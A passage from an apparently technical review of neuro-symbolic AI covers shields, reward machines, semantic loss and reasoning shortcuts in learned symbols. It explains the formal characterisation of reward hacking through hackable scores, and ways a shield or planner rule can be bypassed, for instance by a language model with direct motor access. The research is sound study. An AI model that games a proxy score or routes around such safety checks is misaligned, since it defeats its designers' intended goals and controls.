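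RAIL is less helpful on goals, because a system can reach the top of the assurances scale by meeting safety requirements alone. A warehouse robot guaranteed only to stay out of occupied zones could be rated as highly as one also guaranteed to deliver the parcel. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment is purely qualitative and that practical use will need formal definitions and metrics.

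Rader and Russo's survey covers only hybrids that use ASP and sorts them by which parts people fix in advance and which the system learns. A designer can use the categories to tell whether people wrote a hybrid's rules or the system learned them.

- If the rules are hand-written and the network arrives already trained, an edited rule takes effect in the next plan.
- Hand-written rules can also supply the training signal for the network. A network might learn to recognise "person" only from records of which trips broke the zone rule. If the designer then changes the rule, those records no longer match it, and the network's idea of a person may be wrong for the new one.
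- A trained network can supply facts from which the system learns its own rules. The designer influences the result through examples, background knowledge and limits on the form a rule may take.
- Some systems learn the network and the rules together, which combines all of these difficulties.

Some symbolic rules are learned rather than written by the designer, and these can also miss what the designer intended. Suppose the robot's log contains ten near misses, all involving people on foot. A program that prefers short rules consistent with its examples might learn a rule that stops the robot for pedestrians but not for a person on a forklift. This is the same problem as in the coin game, but in a symbolic component. Unlike with a trained network, the designer can read the rule, notice that it omits people on forklifts and correct it. Rader and Russo find that rule learning still relies heavily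 on hand-written background knowledge and has to severely restrict the rules a program may consider.

### Who holds the goal when a language model calls tools

As of 2026, the most familiar hybrid is a language model that writes code, queries databases and calls other programs. In the warehouse, a dispatcher might type "Take parcel 17 to bay 4 and keep clear of people." The model would then send the route planner a request with a start, a destination and a list of places to avoid.

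The planner has a goal in the STRIPS sense, but the language model wrote it. If the model enters the wrong bay or omits the packing zone, the planner will return a correct route for the wrong task. Chiatti and colleagues point out that the reliability of such systems depends on the tools, on which tool the model selects, and on how it combines the results. In a long task, choosing the wrong tool early can spoil later steps.

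Having the model make a request is still better than letting it steer the robot directly, because the request leaves a record that software can compare with the order. A commercial design that Chu-Carroll and colleagues call an "LLM sandwich" takes this further. A language model translates what the user wants into Cogent, a restricted form of English. An ASP reasoner then solves the problem as stated in Cogent, and a language model presents the answer. The translation can still be wrong, but a person can check it before the solver acts on it.

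The designer can also move the zone rule from the model to the planner, which then rejects any route through an occupied zone regardless of the request. The designer would then implement the 30-second wait by editing the planner. This works only if the planner is the robot's sole means of moving. If the model also has a tool that drives the motors directly, it can bypass the rule.

Even the delivery goal can move out of the learned model, at least in a warehouse. The planner could look up parcel 17 in the order database and reject any destination that doesn't match. The database would then set the goal, and the model would choose how to deliver the parcel. A general assistant has no such database for most requests. When a user asks for help with a difficult letter to a relative, the request is the only statement of the goal, and the model's training determines how it interprets it.

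*Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) proposes giving such a model an explicit graph of goals. Each node is a goal, and each link marks a prerequisite. In Minecraft, for example, a diamond axe requires diamonds, which require an iron pickaxe, and so on down to raw materials. Software finds the part of the graph that resembles the user's request and adds it to the prompt. The designer chooses how binding the graph is, from serving only as advice to having a program check every action the model proposes and reject any whose prerequisites haven't been met.

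The graphs helped a great deal in Minecraft, the only setting where anyone has tested them. On the two hardest groups of tasks, the language model Llama 3.2-Vision succeeded 72.3% and 66.1% of the time with a graph, while the best rival methods reached 7.5% and 11.5%. The gap may be smaller for the much stronger models of late 2026. The graph was also not written by people, but extracted by a language model from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. Leung and colleagues warn that a model prone to mistakes about the order of steps is a doubtful source for a graph meant to correct those mistakes, and they advise treating such a graph as a hypothesis to verify.

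Even with a correct graph and a strict gate, the language model judges whether each goal has been met. In the warehouse, "packing zone clear" would be a prerequisite for "enter packing zone". If the model wrongly marks the zone as clear, the gate opens, and the log shows every step in the proper order. Leung and colleagues consider this silent misclassification the most dangerous failure in such a system. They expect it most often with goals that the model can't verify from the information available to it, such as "the environment is safe". For high-stakes steps, they recommend requiring observed evidence instead of relying on the model's judgment. A warehouse designer could do this by allowing only a pressure sensor in the floor to mark the zone as clear.

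## What can be proved about systems bound by written rules

Researchers have proved that some hybrids will obey their written rules, which is a stronger result than finding that they did so in tests. Each proof depends on assumptions about the training, the sensors or the environment, and the guarantee holds only where those assumptions do. This section begins with two ways of applying the same formula to a network, only one of which guarantees obedience.

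### A penalty and a hard limit

Suppose a warehouse robot's network has three outputs, which are the probabilities that it should go forward, turn left or wait. The rule is that exactly one of the three must be true. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed a penalty that measures how far such outputs are from satisfying a logical formula α:

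L(α, p) = −log Σ (over every x that satisfies α) Π (i true in x) p_i · Π (i false in x) (1 − p_i)

In words, treat each output as a separate coin toss, add up the probabilities of all the combinations that obey the rule, and take the negative logarithm. If the outputs are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, three combinations obey the rule:

| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
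| Left only | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| Wait only | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014 |

They add up to 0.572, so the loss is about 0.56. Outputs of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 would reduce it to about 0.15, and so would 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05, because the loss falls as the outputs concentrate on one move, whether or not that move is right.

Xu and colleagues proved that semantic loss is, up to a constant factor, the only loss that satisfies a short list of axioms. It follows that logically equivalent formulas always produce the same loss, which is not true of penalties based on fuzzy logic. The theorem supports the choice of loss, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained network will follow the rules. In one test, a network had to mark the shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid with some links missing. Adding semantic loss to the training raised the share of valid paths from 7% to 70%. In a second test, on ranking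 types of sushi, the share of valid rankings rose from 3% to 55%.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, put the formula into the network's last layer instead:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability the network would otherwise give to output y for input x, and c is 1 if y obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by Z makes the results add up to 1. In the robot example Z is 0.572, the same sum whose logarithm gave the loss. The probability of "forward only" rises from 0.504 to 0.504/0.572, or 0.88, and the probability of going forward and left at once falls from 0.216 to 0. An output that breaks the rule gets zero probability for any input and any weights, even those of an untrained network, because its original probability is multiplied by zero.

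Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on pictures of terrain from the game Warcraft II, where a network had to mark the easiest route across a 12-by-12 map. On its own, the network produced valid routes 57% of the time. Semantic loss raised this to 61%, and the layer raised it to 100%. The layer also made the network more accurate in this test, increasing the share of routes that exactly matched the correct answer from 55% to 78%.

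Exact layers of this kind scale poorly to larger problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) addresses this by setting one output at a time. For each output, its layer picks the value the network scores highest among those that still allow all the rules to be satisfied. The paper's main theorem covers any network and any satisfiable set of rules, though preparing the rules can take exponential time in the worst case. On 30-by-30 Warcraft maps, earlier exact layers ran out of time, while CASPER's routes were always valid.

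Only 12.1% of those routes were the cheapest, however. The rules required a connected route to the far corner, but the aim of finding a cheap one was left to the network's learned weights. Konathala and colleagues also trained a network with the layer and then removed the layer, and only 9.4% of the network's routes on the large maps were valid. Training with the rules had taught the network very little about obeying them, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to keep the layer.

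### Shields, step by step

A robot can obey a rule at every step and still reach a position from which it can no longer avoid breaking it. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a shield that looks far enough ahead. A small grid is enough to follow the method:

```
A  B  C      B: oil on the floor
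D  E  F      E: stairwell
G  H  I
```

The robot starts at A, has to reach C, and must never fall into the stairwell.

1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. Here the rule is G ¬stairwell. Software turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whatever the rule needs it to remember and has an error state for violations.
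2. The designer also writes an abstract model of what each action might lead to. It needs no probabilities and can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule. In this model each move takes the robot one cell north, south, east or west, except that on B any move may end with a slide south into E.
3. Software combines the rule and the model into a game. The robot chooses a move, and an imaginary opponent chooses the worst outcome that the model allows. Working backwards, the software marks E as lost, then B, because every move from B might end in E. Every other cell has at least one move to a cell that isn't lost, so the marking stops.
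4. The shield is the list of moves from each remaining cell that can't end in a lost cell. At A the robot may only go south. At D it may go north or south, and at H it may go east or west.

The robot therefore takes six moves around the bottom of the grid instead of two across the top. Standing on B breaks no rule, so a checker that tested only the next cell would have let the robot go there.

Rules about time work the same way, with more states in the automaton. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a 100-litre water tank has an inlet valve that must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Water can enter at up to 2 litres per second, so opening the valve might add six litres before it can close again. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

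A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose and replace any unsafe choice. The second version works even with a network that can't be retrained. It also has to stay on after training, because the learner may still choose unsafe actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that if the real environment never does anything the model rules out, the shielded system never breaks the rule during training or afterwards, whatever the learner tries. They also proved that the shield always leaves at least one action available and blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far could then cause a violation, no matter what the learner did next.

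### When the model or the sensor is wrong

If the oil has spread to H and nobody has updated the model, the shield still lets the robot onto H, and from there it may slide north into the stairwell. The mathematics is still correct, but it applies to a floor with oil only on B.

The published construction has another weakness in such cases. To make the game solvable, Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the robot. So once the shield observes something the model rules out, it stops blocking anything. For instance, if the robot slid harmlessly from G to H, the shield would from then on let it drive into the stairwell. A designer would do better to have the system stop and call for help whenever an observation contradicts the model.

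Faulty perception can cause a shield to fail even when the model is right. If the position sensor reports G while the robot is at D, the shield allows a move east, even though the stairwell is east of D.

The original experiments didn't test either kind of failure. In two grid worlds, only the robots without shields incurred penalties. A shielded simulated car learned to drive around a block without crashing, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the score. The shielded systems learned at least as well as the others, and often faster. But the models of the grid worlds were exact, and the Seaquest shield read its inputs from the simulator's internal state, while the learner received only the screen image. The results are good evidence that shields needn't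 reduce capability, but they don't show how well designers can model a real warehouse.

Later work relaxes these assumptions. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses the same kind of safety game for environments whose workings the designer doesn't know, so the model has to come from observation and can be wrong about anything that hasn't happened yet. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites shields for settings the system can only partly observe, as well as probabilistic shields, which limit the risk of a violation instead of ruling it out.

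A limit on the risk of each move can still allow a high total risk. Suppose a robot crossing the oil at B has a 1% chance of sliding into the stairwell, and the designer allows any move with a risk of up to 2%. The robot can then take the short route. Over 100 trips, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep the robot safe over its whole working life, a designer has to limit the total risk, and Marra and colleagues warn that reasoning over longer horizons can take far more computation.

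### Reward machines: a whole goal in writing

Shields leave the aim in the reward, which is usually a piece of program code that the learner can't inspect. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write the aim as a finite automaton, which moves between a few states as events happen and pays out rewards along the way. Their running example is an office robot that must fetch coffee and deliver it without breaking any decorations. With a plant in place of the decorations, the whole goal fits in four lines:

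| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee, not the plant | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot touches the plant | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office, not the plant | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot touches the plant | End | 0 |

After any other event, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. Arriving at the office therefore earns a reward only if the robot has already fetched the coffee. The learner needs both the machine's state and the robot's position as input, since the right move depends on both.

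Because the machine is explicit, software can also use it to speed up learning. After each real step, the software works out what the machine would have done from each of its states and gives all the results to the learner. A robot that enters the office without coffee receives no reward, but it still learns that the same step with coffee would have brought a reward of 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that a simple learner trained this way ends up with an optimal policy, a way of choosing actions that gets the most reward on average. The learner keeps a table with an entry for each combination of position, machine state and action, and the proof requires it to try every combination infinitely often.

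This is the clearest case of a designer writing a whole goal in symbols and a learner then pursuing it. Under its assumptions, the written goal decides what the system does, but those assumptions are hard to meet. Large problems need a neural network in place of the table, and the guarantee of convergence is then lost. The guarantee also requires endless practice in every situation, which the agent in the coin game lacked because it never saw a coin away from the end of the level during training.

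Even a perfect learner may not do what the designer meant by "never touch the plant". Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, say by 1% per step. Suppose a short route delivers the coffee on the tenth step but has a 5% chance of brushing the plant, while a safe route delivers it on the twentieth. The expected discounted reward is 0.95 × 0.99^9, or 0.87, for the short route and 0.99^19, or 0.83, for the safe one, so the optimal robot takes the short route and touches the plant on one trip in 20. In a reward machine, "never" means only that the robot gets no reward after touching the plant. A designer who means "never" literally should add a shield to protect the plant and use the reward machine only for the delivery.

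Reward machines also need someone to supply a labelling function that detects events such as "coffee" and "plant", and if the function mislabels an event, the machine rewards the wrong behaviour. A reward machine is a finite automaton, so it can't keep an unlimited count. It can require three deliveries, but it can't require the number of deliveries to match the number of requests unless the designer sets a maximum.

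### Goals that an ordinary reward can't express

Most reinforcement learning uses a simpler kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways for a designer to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that captures them.

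For example, suppose a robot visits two doors in turn at night and must leave exactly one of them open. Its state records only which door it is at. Let f be the reward for what it does at the first door and g the reward for what it does at the second.

- Opening only the first door must beat opening both, so f(open) + g(shut) > f(open) + g(open), and therefore g(shut) > g(open).
- Opening only the second door must beat opening neither, so f(shut) + g(open) > f(shut) + g(shut), and therefore g(open) > g(shut).

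These requirements contradict each other, so no choice of numbers will work. The right action at the second door depends on what happened at the first, but the reward can't depend on that. A reward machine that records whether the first door is open solves the problem. Another ordinary-sounding example, from Abel and colleagues, is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

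Some of the impossible tasks matter less than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples compares two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. But the problem also arises in less unusual cases. When Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, some were inexpressible under nearly every condition they tried.

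They also found an efficient algorithm that either produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. They proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward working in both, so a designer who doesn't know where the system will run may be unable to write the right reward. Rewards made up of several numbers are more flexible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which are policies that always choose the same action in the same state.

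### Goals that no learner can be sure of reaching

Temporal logic can express many of the tasks that Markov rewards can't, so a designer might prefer to give the learner a temporal-logic formula directly. The usual standard for a guarantee is that after a limited number of interactions the learner will, with high probability, have a policy close to the best possible. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a learner can meet this standard only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. This includes "deliver the coffee within 20 steps" but excludes "eventually deliver the coffee" and "never touch the plant".

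Suppose a robot must never touch a plant and can use either of two aisles. In the first it cannot touch the plant, and in the second it has a one-in-a-million chance of touching it on each pass. After a thousand passes through each, the aisles will almost certainly look the same. But a robot that uses the second aisle forever is certain to touch the plant eventually, so only the first aisle satisfies the rule. However much practice the designer allows, there is some environment where the chance of failure is too small to show up during practice.

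A shield can still guarantee a "never" rule because the designer gives it a model of what can and can't happen. Yang and colleagues' result applies to learners when nothing is assumed about the environment. Guaranteeing a permanent safety rule therefore requires knowledge that trial and error can't supply. Discounting avoids this difficulty by changing the goal so that later events count less. At a discount of 1% per step, anything that happens after a thousand steps has almost no weight.

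### Scores that can't be gamed

A designer who can't write down the true goal might write a simpler score and hope that improving it never does harm. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a score unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They proved that when a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a score is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if the score or the true reward is constant. The guarantee is useless in the constant cases.

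Leaving something out of a score can be enough to break the condition. Suppose deliveries to bays 4 and 5 are equally valuable to the warehouse, but the designer's score counts only those to bay 4. The robot makes one choice each day.

| Policy | Designer's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always deliver to bay 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Always deliver to bay 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Always stay idle | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver to bay 4 on 10% of days, otherwise stay idle | 0.1 | 0.1 |

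If only the first three policies are available, the score is unhackable, because the only way to raise it is to switch to bay 4, which never lowers the true reward. Adding the fourth policy makes the score hackable, because a robot that switches to it from bay 5 raises its score from 0 to 0.1 while the true reward falls from 1 to 0.1.

The condition is very strict, however. A robot that maximised the designer's score would always deliver to bay 4, as the warehouse wants. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in which a score that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the score earns less true reward than the reference policy. The bay 4 score isn't hackable by this definition, because the policy that maximises it earns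 a true reward of 1, the most any policy can earn. Skalse and colleagues' theorem therefore shows that a designer can't count on every improvement in the score being a real one, including the partial improvements that a learner makes on the way to the maximum, but it doesn't show that every imperfect score leads to disaster.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that useful unhackable scores always exist when the system chooses from a finite list of policies. This favours hybrids in which a symbolic component restricts the system to a fixed list of plans. But to check that a given score is safe for a given list, the designer has to know how the true reward ranks the plans on it. That may be feasible for a dozen delivery routes, but it is much harder for a general assistant.

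## Whether learned symbols keep their intended meaning

A shield that makes a car stop for pedestrians works only if the symbol "pedestrian" is true whenever someone is in the road. In most hybrids, a neural network's output determines when the symbol is true. McDermott's warning about wishful mnemonics applies here because the symbol gets its meaning from training, not from the name the designer gave it.

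The most direct way to teach a network the pedestrian symbol is to have people mark the pedestrians in thousands of images. This labeling is expensive, so many hybrids train the network only on final answers and rely on the written rules to determine what each symbol means.

### Learning digits from their sums

The standard example comes from *DeepProbLog* (2018), which introduced a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic. The network sees two images of handwritten digits, and the training data give only their sum. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) writes the rule essentially like this:

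```
addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,A), digit(Y,B), Z is A+B.
```

Here "digit" is a neural predicate, a symbol whose truth a network estimates. For each image the network outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the readings that give the known answer:

p(y | x) = Σ (over every reading c that gives y under the rules) p(c | x)

Suppose the known sum is 1, so the left and right images must be 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. If the network gives the left image a 0.6 chance of being 0 and a 0.3 chance of being 1, and gives the right image chances of 0.2 and 0.5, the probability of the correct sum is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. Training adjusts the network to increase this probability. Adding 0.01 to the left image's chance of being 0 increases the probability of the correct sum by 0.005, while adding 0.01 to its chance of being 1 increases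 it by only 0.002. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the left image as 0, even though the network was never given a label for that image.

A network trained on the sums of digit pairs can learn to read the individual digits very well if it sees enough pairs. If it reads every 3 the same way, it can get a sum of 6 from two 3s only by reading each one as 3, and the same reasoning applies to every other digit.

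### Right answers from wrong symbols

It can also fail without any sign of failure in the answers. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over symbols, p(C | X), that meets two conditions:

- It achieves the highest likelihood on the training answers that any setting of the network's weights can achieve.
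- It differs from p*(G | X), the distribution of the true symbols.

More training can't remove a shortcut, because the training answers contain no error to correct.

In Marra and colleagues' three-digit puzzle, the network's only guidance is that the first two digits add up to the third. Let f(n) be the network's reading of images of the digit n. The rule requires f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b) whenever a + b is at most 9. Since f(0) + f(0) = f(0), f(0) must be 0. Likewise, f(2) = 2f(1), f(3) = 3f(1), and so on up to f(9) = 9f(1). No reading can exceed 9, so f(1) is either 1 or 0. If it is 1, the network reads every digit correctly. If it is 0, the network reads every image as 0. Both solutions satisfy the rule, so excluding the wrong one requires more information, such as a label on the 1s.

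A network can likewise satisfy the safety rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" trivially, by never reporting a pedestrian. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this trivial satisfaction from cases where the network learns a different meaning for the symbol.

The best-known example of learned symbols departing from their intended meaning involves a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian and may otherwise go. The training labels record only whether stopping was right.

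| What the image shows | Right answer | Readings that give the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both |
| Both | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both |

A network that takes the whole image as input can combine these readings in 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. One is intended, and the other 26 are shortcuts, including one in which the network swaps the two names.

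Now suppose the designer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. With the names swapped, the ambulance drives at pedestrians. In fact 15 of the 27 combinations would send it towards a pedestrian in at least one situation, because only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of them report a pedestrian whenever one is present. (Training doesn't pick among the 27 at random, so this isn't a probability.)

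The original car would have passed every test of its driving. The fault becomes dangerous when the designer edits the rule, and being able to edit the rule was a main reason for writing it down. A formal proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true wouldn't help either, because the symbol doesn't reliably track real pedestrians.

Even when designers specify the whole goal, a network can learn the wrong meanings for its symbols. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Umili and colleagues on reward machines whose events a network has to recognise. In one task, the agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door, while avoiding lava. Either item may come first, so the agent still earns full reward if the network swaps "pickaxe" and "gem". The agent does this task properly, but the swap can cause errors in a new task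 that treats the two items differently.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues' 2023 theorem generalises the count. Let α be a possible way of turning true symbols into learned ones, and let β be the written rules, which turn symbols into an answer. The number of shortcuts is

Σ (over every α the network can learn) 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The bracket is 1 if α gives the right answer on every combination of true symbols g that occurs in training, and 0 otherwise. The final −1 excludes the intended reading from the count. If the network can learn any α and the data include every combination, the sum equals the product of nⁿ over all answers, where n is the number of combinations that lead to each answer. For the car, this is 1¹ × 3³ = 27.

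The formula covers only deterministic shortcuts, where the network always assigns the same symbols to the same situation. Its result depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. Changing the car example shows how much each factor can matter.

| Change to the car example | Readings that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 26 |
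| No training image shows a red light and a pedestrian together | 36 | 35 |
| People label every image that shows only a pedestrian | 9 | 8 |
| The network must be able to redraw the scene from its symbols | 6 | 5 |
| One network sees only the light, another only the road | 1 | 0 |

Reconstruction, which means redrawing the scene from the symbols, stops the network from giving two situations the same symbols, but the network can still swap one symbol for another. Using separate networks for the light and the road removes every shortcut in this example. An empty scene must give "go", so neither network can output "red" or "pedestrian" for it. A scene with only a red light must give "stop", and the road network's input is the same as in the empty scene, so the light network has to output "red". The same reasoning fixes the meaning of "pedestrian". But this method requires first dividing each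 image into the part with the light and the part with the road, using hand-drawn boxes or another trained detector.

A designer can also change the rules, for instance by adding that a light is never red and green at once. If a person is crossing at a green light and the network identifies the light correctly, it then can't label the person as a red light. Changing the rules isn't always possible. In arithmetic, for example, a designer can't add rules to make digits easier to tell apart.

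*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. "Red light or pedestrian" means the same if its two terms are swapped, so the rule doesn't distinguish them. Designers can look for such symmetries before training. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes one tool that estimates the number of shortcuts and another that checks whether any exist.

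The overview also gives conditions under which training on final answers alone guarantees the right symbols. Each image must determine its true symbols, and the true symbols must determine the answer through correct rules. There must be no deterministic shortcuts. The highest probability that the reasoning step gives any answer must also fall when the network splits its probability between readings that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog meets this last condition. Under these assumptions, a network that reaches the highest possible likelihood has learned the intended symbols, at least for the situations in its training data.

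### How often networks take them

Training might rarely find a shortcut that exists in theory. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 with three kinds of hybrid: DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. One task was to add two digits, and the other was to say whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s. The training data covered every combination. For each method and task, the researchers collected 30 networks with nearly perfect likelihood and checked whether their symbols had the intended meaning.

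On the three-bit task, every network had learned a shortcut. On addition, the share of networks that had learned one was 97% for DeepProbLog, 83% for semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero in all six cases. This would not rule out shortcuts on every task. Reading every 0 as 1 and vice versa gives wrong answers with three bits but always gives right ones with two, so that shortcut would still be possible on a two-bit task.

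Separate processing also failed in an experiment with incomplete data. The networks were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each with two even or two odd digits. The even pairs were 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8, in either order. If a network reads 6 as t, it can get the sums right only by reading 0 as 6 − t, 2 as 8 − t, 4 as 10 − t and 8 as t + 2. These are all digits when t is anything from 1 to 6, which gives six possible readings. The odd digits also have six, so there are 36 combined readings. All but the correct one, 35 in total, are shortcuts.

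Marconato and colleagues scored the networks with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs up to 100. All three methods scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but below 1 on the digits.

In theory, labels for 4 and 9 should have been enough, since reading 4 correctly forces t to be 6 and a label for 9 does the same for the odd digits. But adding those labels left DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks below 1 on the digits and raised semantic loss only to 21.5. The guarantee applies to networks that reach the optimum, and DeepProbLog's score of 85 on the sums suggests it was still well short of that. Adding a penalty for using only a few of the ten digits helped a lot. With both the labels and the penalty, DeepProbLog reached 88.0 and Logic Tensor Networks 98.6. Semantic loss reached only 41.5, probably because its extra neural layer for predicting the sum can compensate for wrong digits.

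Training on several tasks at once worked better. The networks saw three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Networks trained only on the sums could read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get every sum right, and they scored about zero on the digits. That reading gets the product of 1 and 3 wrong, giving 0 × 4 = 0 instead of 3. Networks trained on both sums and products scored between 98.3 and 99.8 on the digits. The designer's difficulty is finding a second task that separates the right symbols and collecting answers for it.

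### The cost of correct symbols in driving

The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with about 16,000 training frames. The system had to choose among four actions, such as stopping or turning left, using 21 yes-or-no symbols. Marconato and colleagues calculated that the number of readings that fit the rules has more than 900 digits.

One test compared several ways of training DeepProbLog and also included a concept bottleneck model. In a bottleneck model, a network learns from human labels to predict named concepts, and a further layer uses those concepts to choose the answer. The version tested could also use extra concepts that nobody had named.

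| Method | F1 on actions | F1 on symbols |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a penalty for using few symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With human labels for the symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Labels raised the score for the symbols by about 21 points and lowered the score for the actions by about 3. The symbols were still far from reliable, partly because many of the human labels relevant to left turns were wrong. A safety rule that depended on these symbols would often have been triggered at the wrong time.

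The bottleneck model did slightly better than labelled DeepProbLog on both measures, but its last layer is learned, so the designer has no written rule that the actions must follow. The 2025 overview warns that when a system learns its rules as well as its symbols, it can have far more shortcuts, and it may learn wrong rules even when its symbols are correct.

These experiments are small by the standards of 2026, and Rader and Russo find that most datasets for hybrids using answer set programming contain simple inputs unlike real scenes. But the ambiguity comes from the rules and the data, so a larger network trained in the same way would face it too.

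### Fewer labels, or a warning instead

Full labelling is the most dependable remedy, but in the worst case it has to cover every combination of symbols, and that number doubles with each new yes-or-no symbol. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses only a handful of examples of each concept, labelled by people, and the network classifies a new image by its similarity to them. The paper reports significantly better concepts, including on the driving dataset BDD-OIA. The method assumes that examples of a concept form a cluster in the network's internal representation. According to the 2025 overview, it did not prevent all shortcuts on the driving data.

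Another approach is to leave the shortcuts in place but make the system show which symbols they affect. Ordinary hybrids do this badly. Suppose a network cannot tell whether an image shows a red light or a pedestrian, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Many hybrids treat the two as independent, so they calculate a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that neither is there, which leaves "stop" with a probability of only 0.75. Training penalises this low probability, and the network can avoid the penalty by becoming certain of one symbol, whether or not it is the right one.

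A method called bears works around this by training an ensemble, usually of 5 to 10 networks, to interpret symbols differently while still giving the right answers. One network might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Their averaged prediction is then uncertain about those two symbols but confident about green lights, on which the networks agree. A cautious designer could make the ambulance stop whenever the ensemble is uncertain about a pedestrian. NeSyDM, a more recent method, uses a single network that can represent links between symbols. It matched or beat bears in tests of how well confidence reflected accuracy.

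People can also use this uncertainty to choose which concepts to label. The overview describes experiments in which labeling the concepts with the highest uncertainty under bears corrected shortcuts with fewer labels than standard selection methods needed.

People can also correct symbols while a system is running, but Marra and colleagues point out that this requires concepts that users understand and can act on. Someone also has to check the recorded symbols. If a car stops for a pedestrian but records "red light", a supervisor who watches only its driving sees the correct action and has no reason to open the log. If the network has only swapped two names, an engineer can swap them back after training, but renaming can't separate two things that share one symbol.

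### Meanings from pretrained models

Large pretrained models may make it easier to give symbols their intended meaning. A model trained on huge numbers of captioned images learns from many contexts in which pedestrians and red lights aren't interchangeable, much as it would if it were trained on many tasks at once. Label-free concept bottleneck models draw on this knowledge to name concepts without human labels.

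Pretraining alone isn't enough to ensure that learned symbols keep their intended meaning. The BDD-OIA systems in the 2023 experiments took their input from a pretrained object detector, and DeepProbLog still scored only 39.4 on the symbols when it learned from actions alone. The detector supplied useful features, but nothing tied them to the names in the rules.

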